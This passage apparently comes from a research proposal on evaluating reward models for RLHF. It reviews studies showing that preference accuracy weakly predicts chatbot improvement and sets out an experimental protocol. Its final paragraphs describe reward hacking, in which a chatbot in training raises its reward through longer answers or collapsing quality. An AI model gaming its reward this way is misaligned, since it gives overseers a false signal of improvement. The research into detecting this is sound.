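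*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link in a larger test, which trained four language models with 13 reward models each. It also tested a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error when the rejected answer scores below the chatbot's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce such an answer. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used to train the chatbot.

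*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models tailored to individual users, which guided a chatbot's choice of each word instead of being used to retrain it. It compared each reward model's accuracy with its "policy accuracy", the share of answer pairs in which the combined score of chatbot and reward model favours the preferred answer. On a dataset of summaries, Kendall's tau between the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models therefore had the higher policy accuracy only 54–66% of the time.

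Those figures measure ranking, not the quality of the chatbot's writing. In a separate test, the chatbot wrote titles for researchers' abstracts, and Rezk and colleagues measured how much the words in those titles overlapped with the real ones. Reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical overlap. The reward models were small, and word overlap is a crude measure of quality, so the result may not hold for ordinary RLHF.

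A reward model's accuracy is much more informative when the model only picks the best of several finished answers than when it is used for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and task performance was 0.87. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, performance levelled off, and models scoring 49.8% and 68.5% gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different starting models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that accuracy was more strongly linked to performance for picking answers than for reinforcement learning.

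The protocol should therefore start with the test that needs less compute, in which every final reward model picks among 16 answers to prompts from the held-out source. Reinforcement learning can follow, using the reward models from tuned pooled training, V-REx and V-REx's two controls. With these four methods, six sources and three repeats, that makes 72 chatbot training runs, all starting from the language model that the reward models are based on.

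People following the held-out source's instructions should judge the answers, because the reward model's own score can rise while the answers get worse. *R-Align* (2026) trained two chatbots using two judge models with similar benchmark accuracy, one for each. The reward rose steadily for both, but one chatbot improved while the other's performance collapsed. A separate reward model such as ArmoRM is cheaper than human judges, but it may share the length bias that the experiment is meant to detect.

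The experimenter should also run the chatbot test if the invariant and pooled reward models tie on preference accuracy, because the invariant one could still be better to train against. Answer length may decide few of the test pairs, but a chatbot in training can keep writing longer answers for as long as the reward rises. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports this pattern with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer lengths much more stable.
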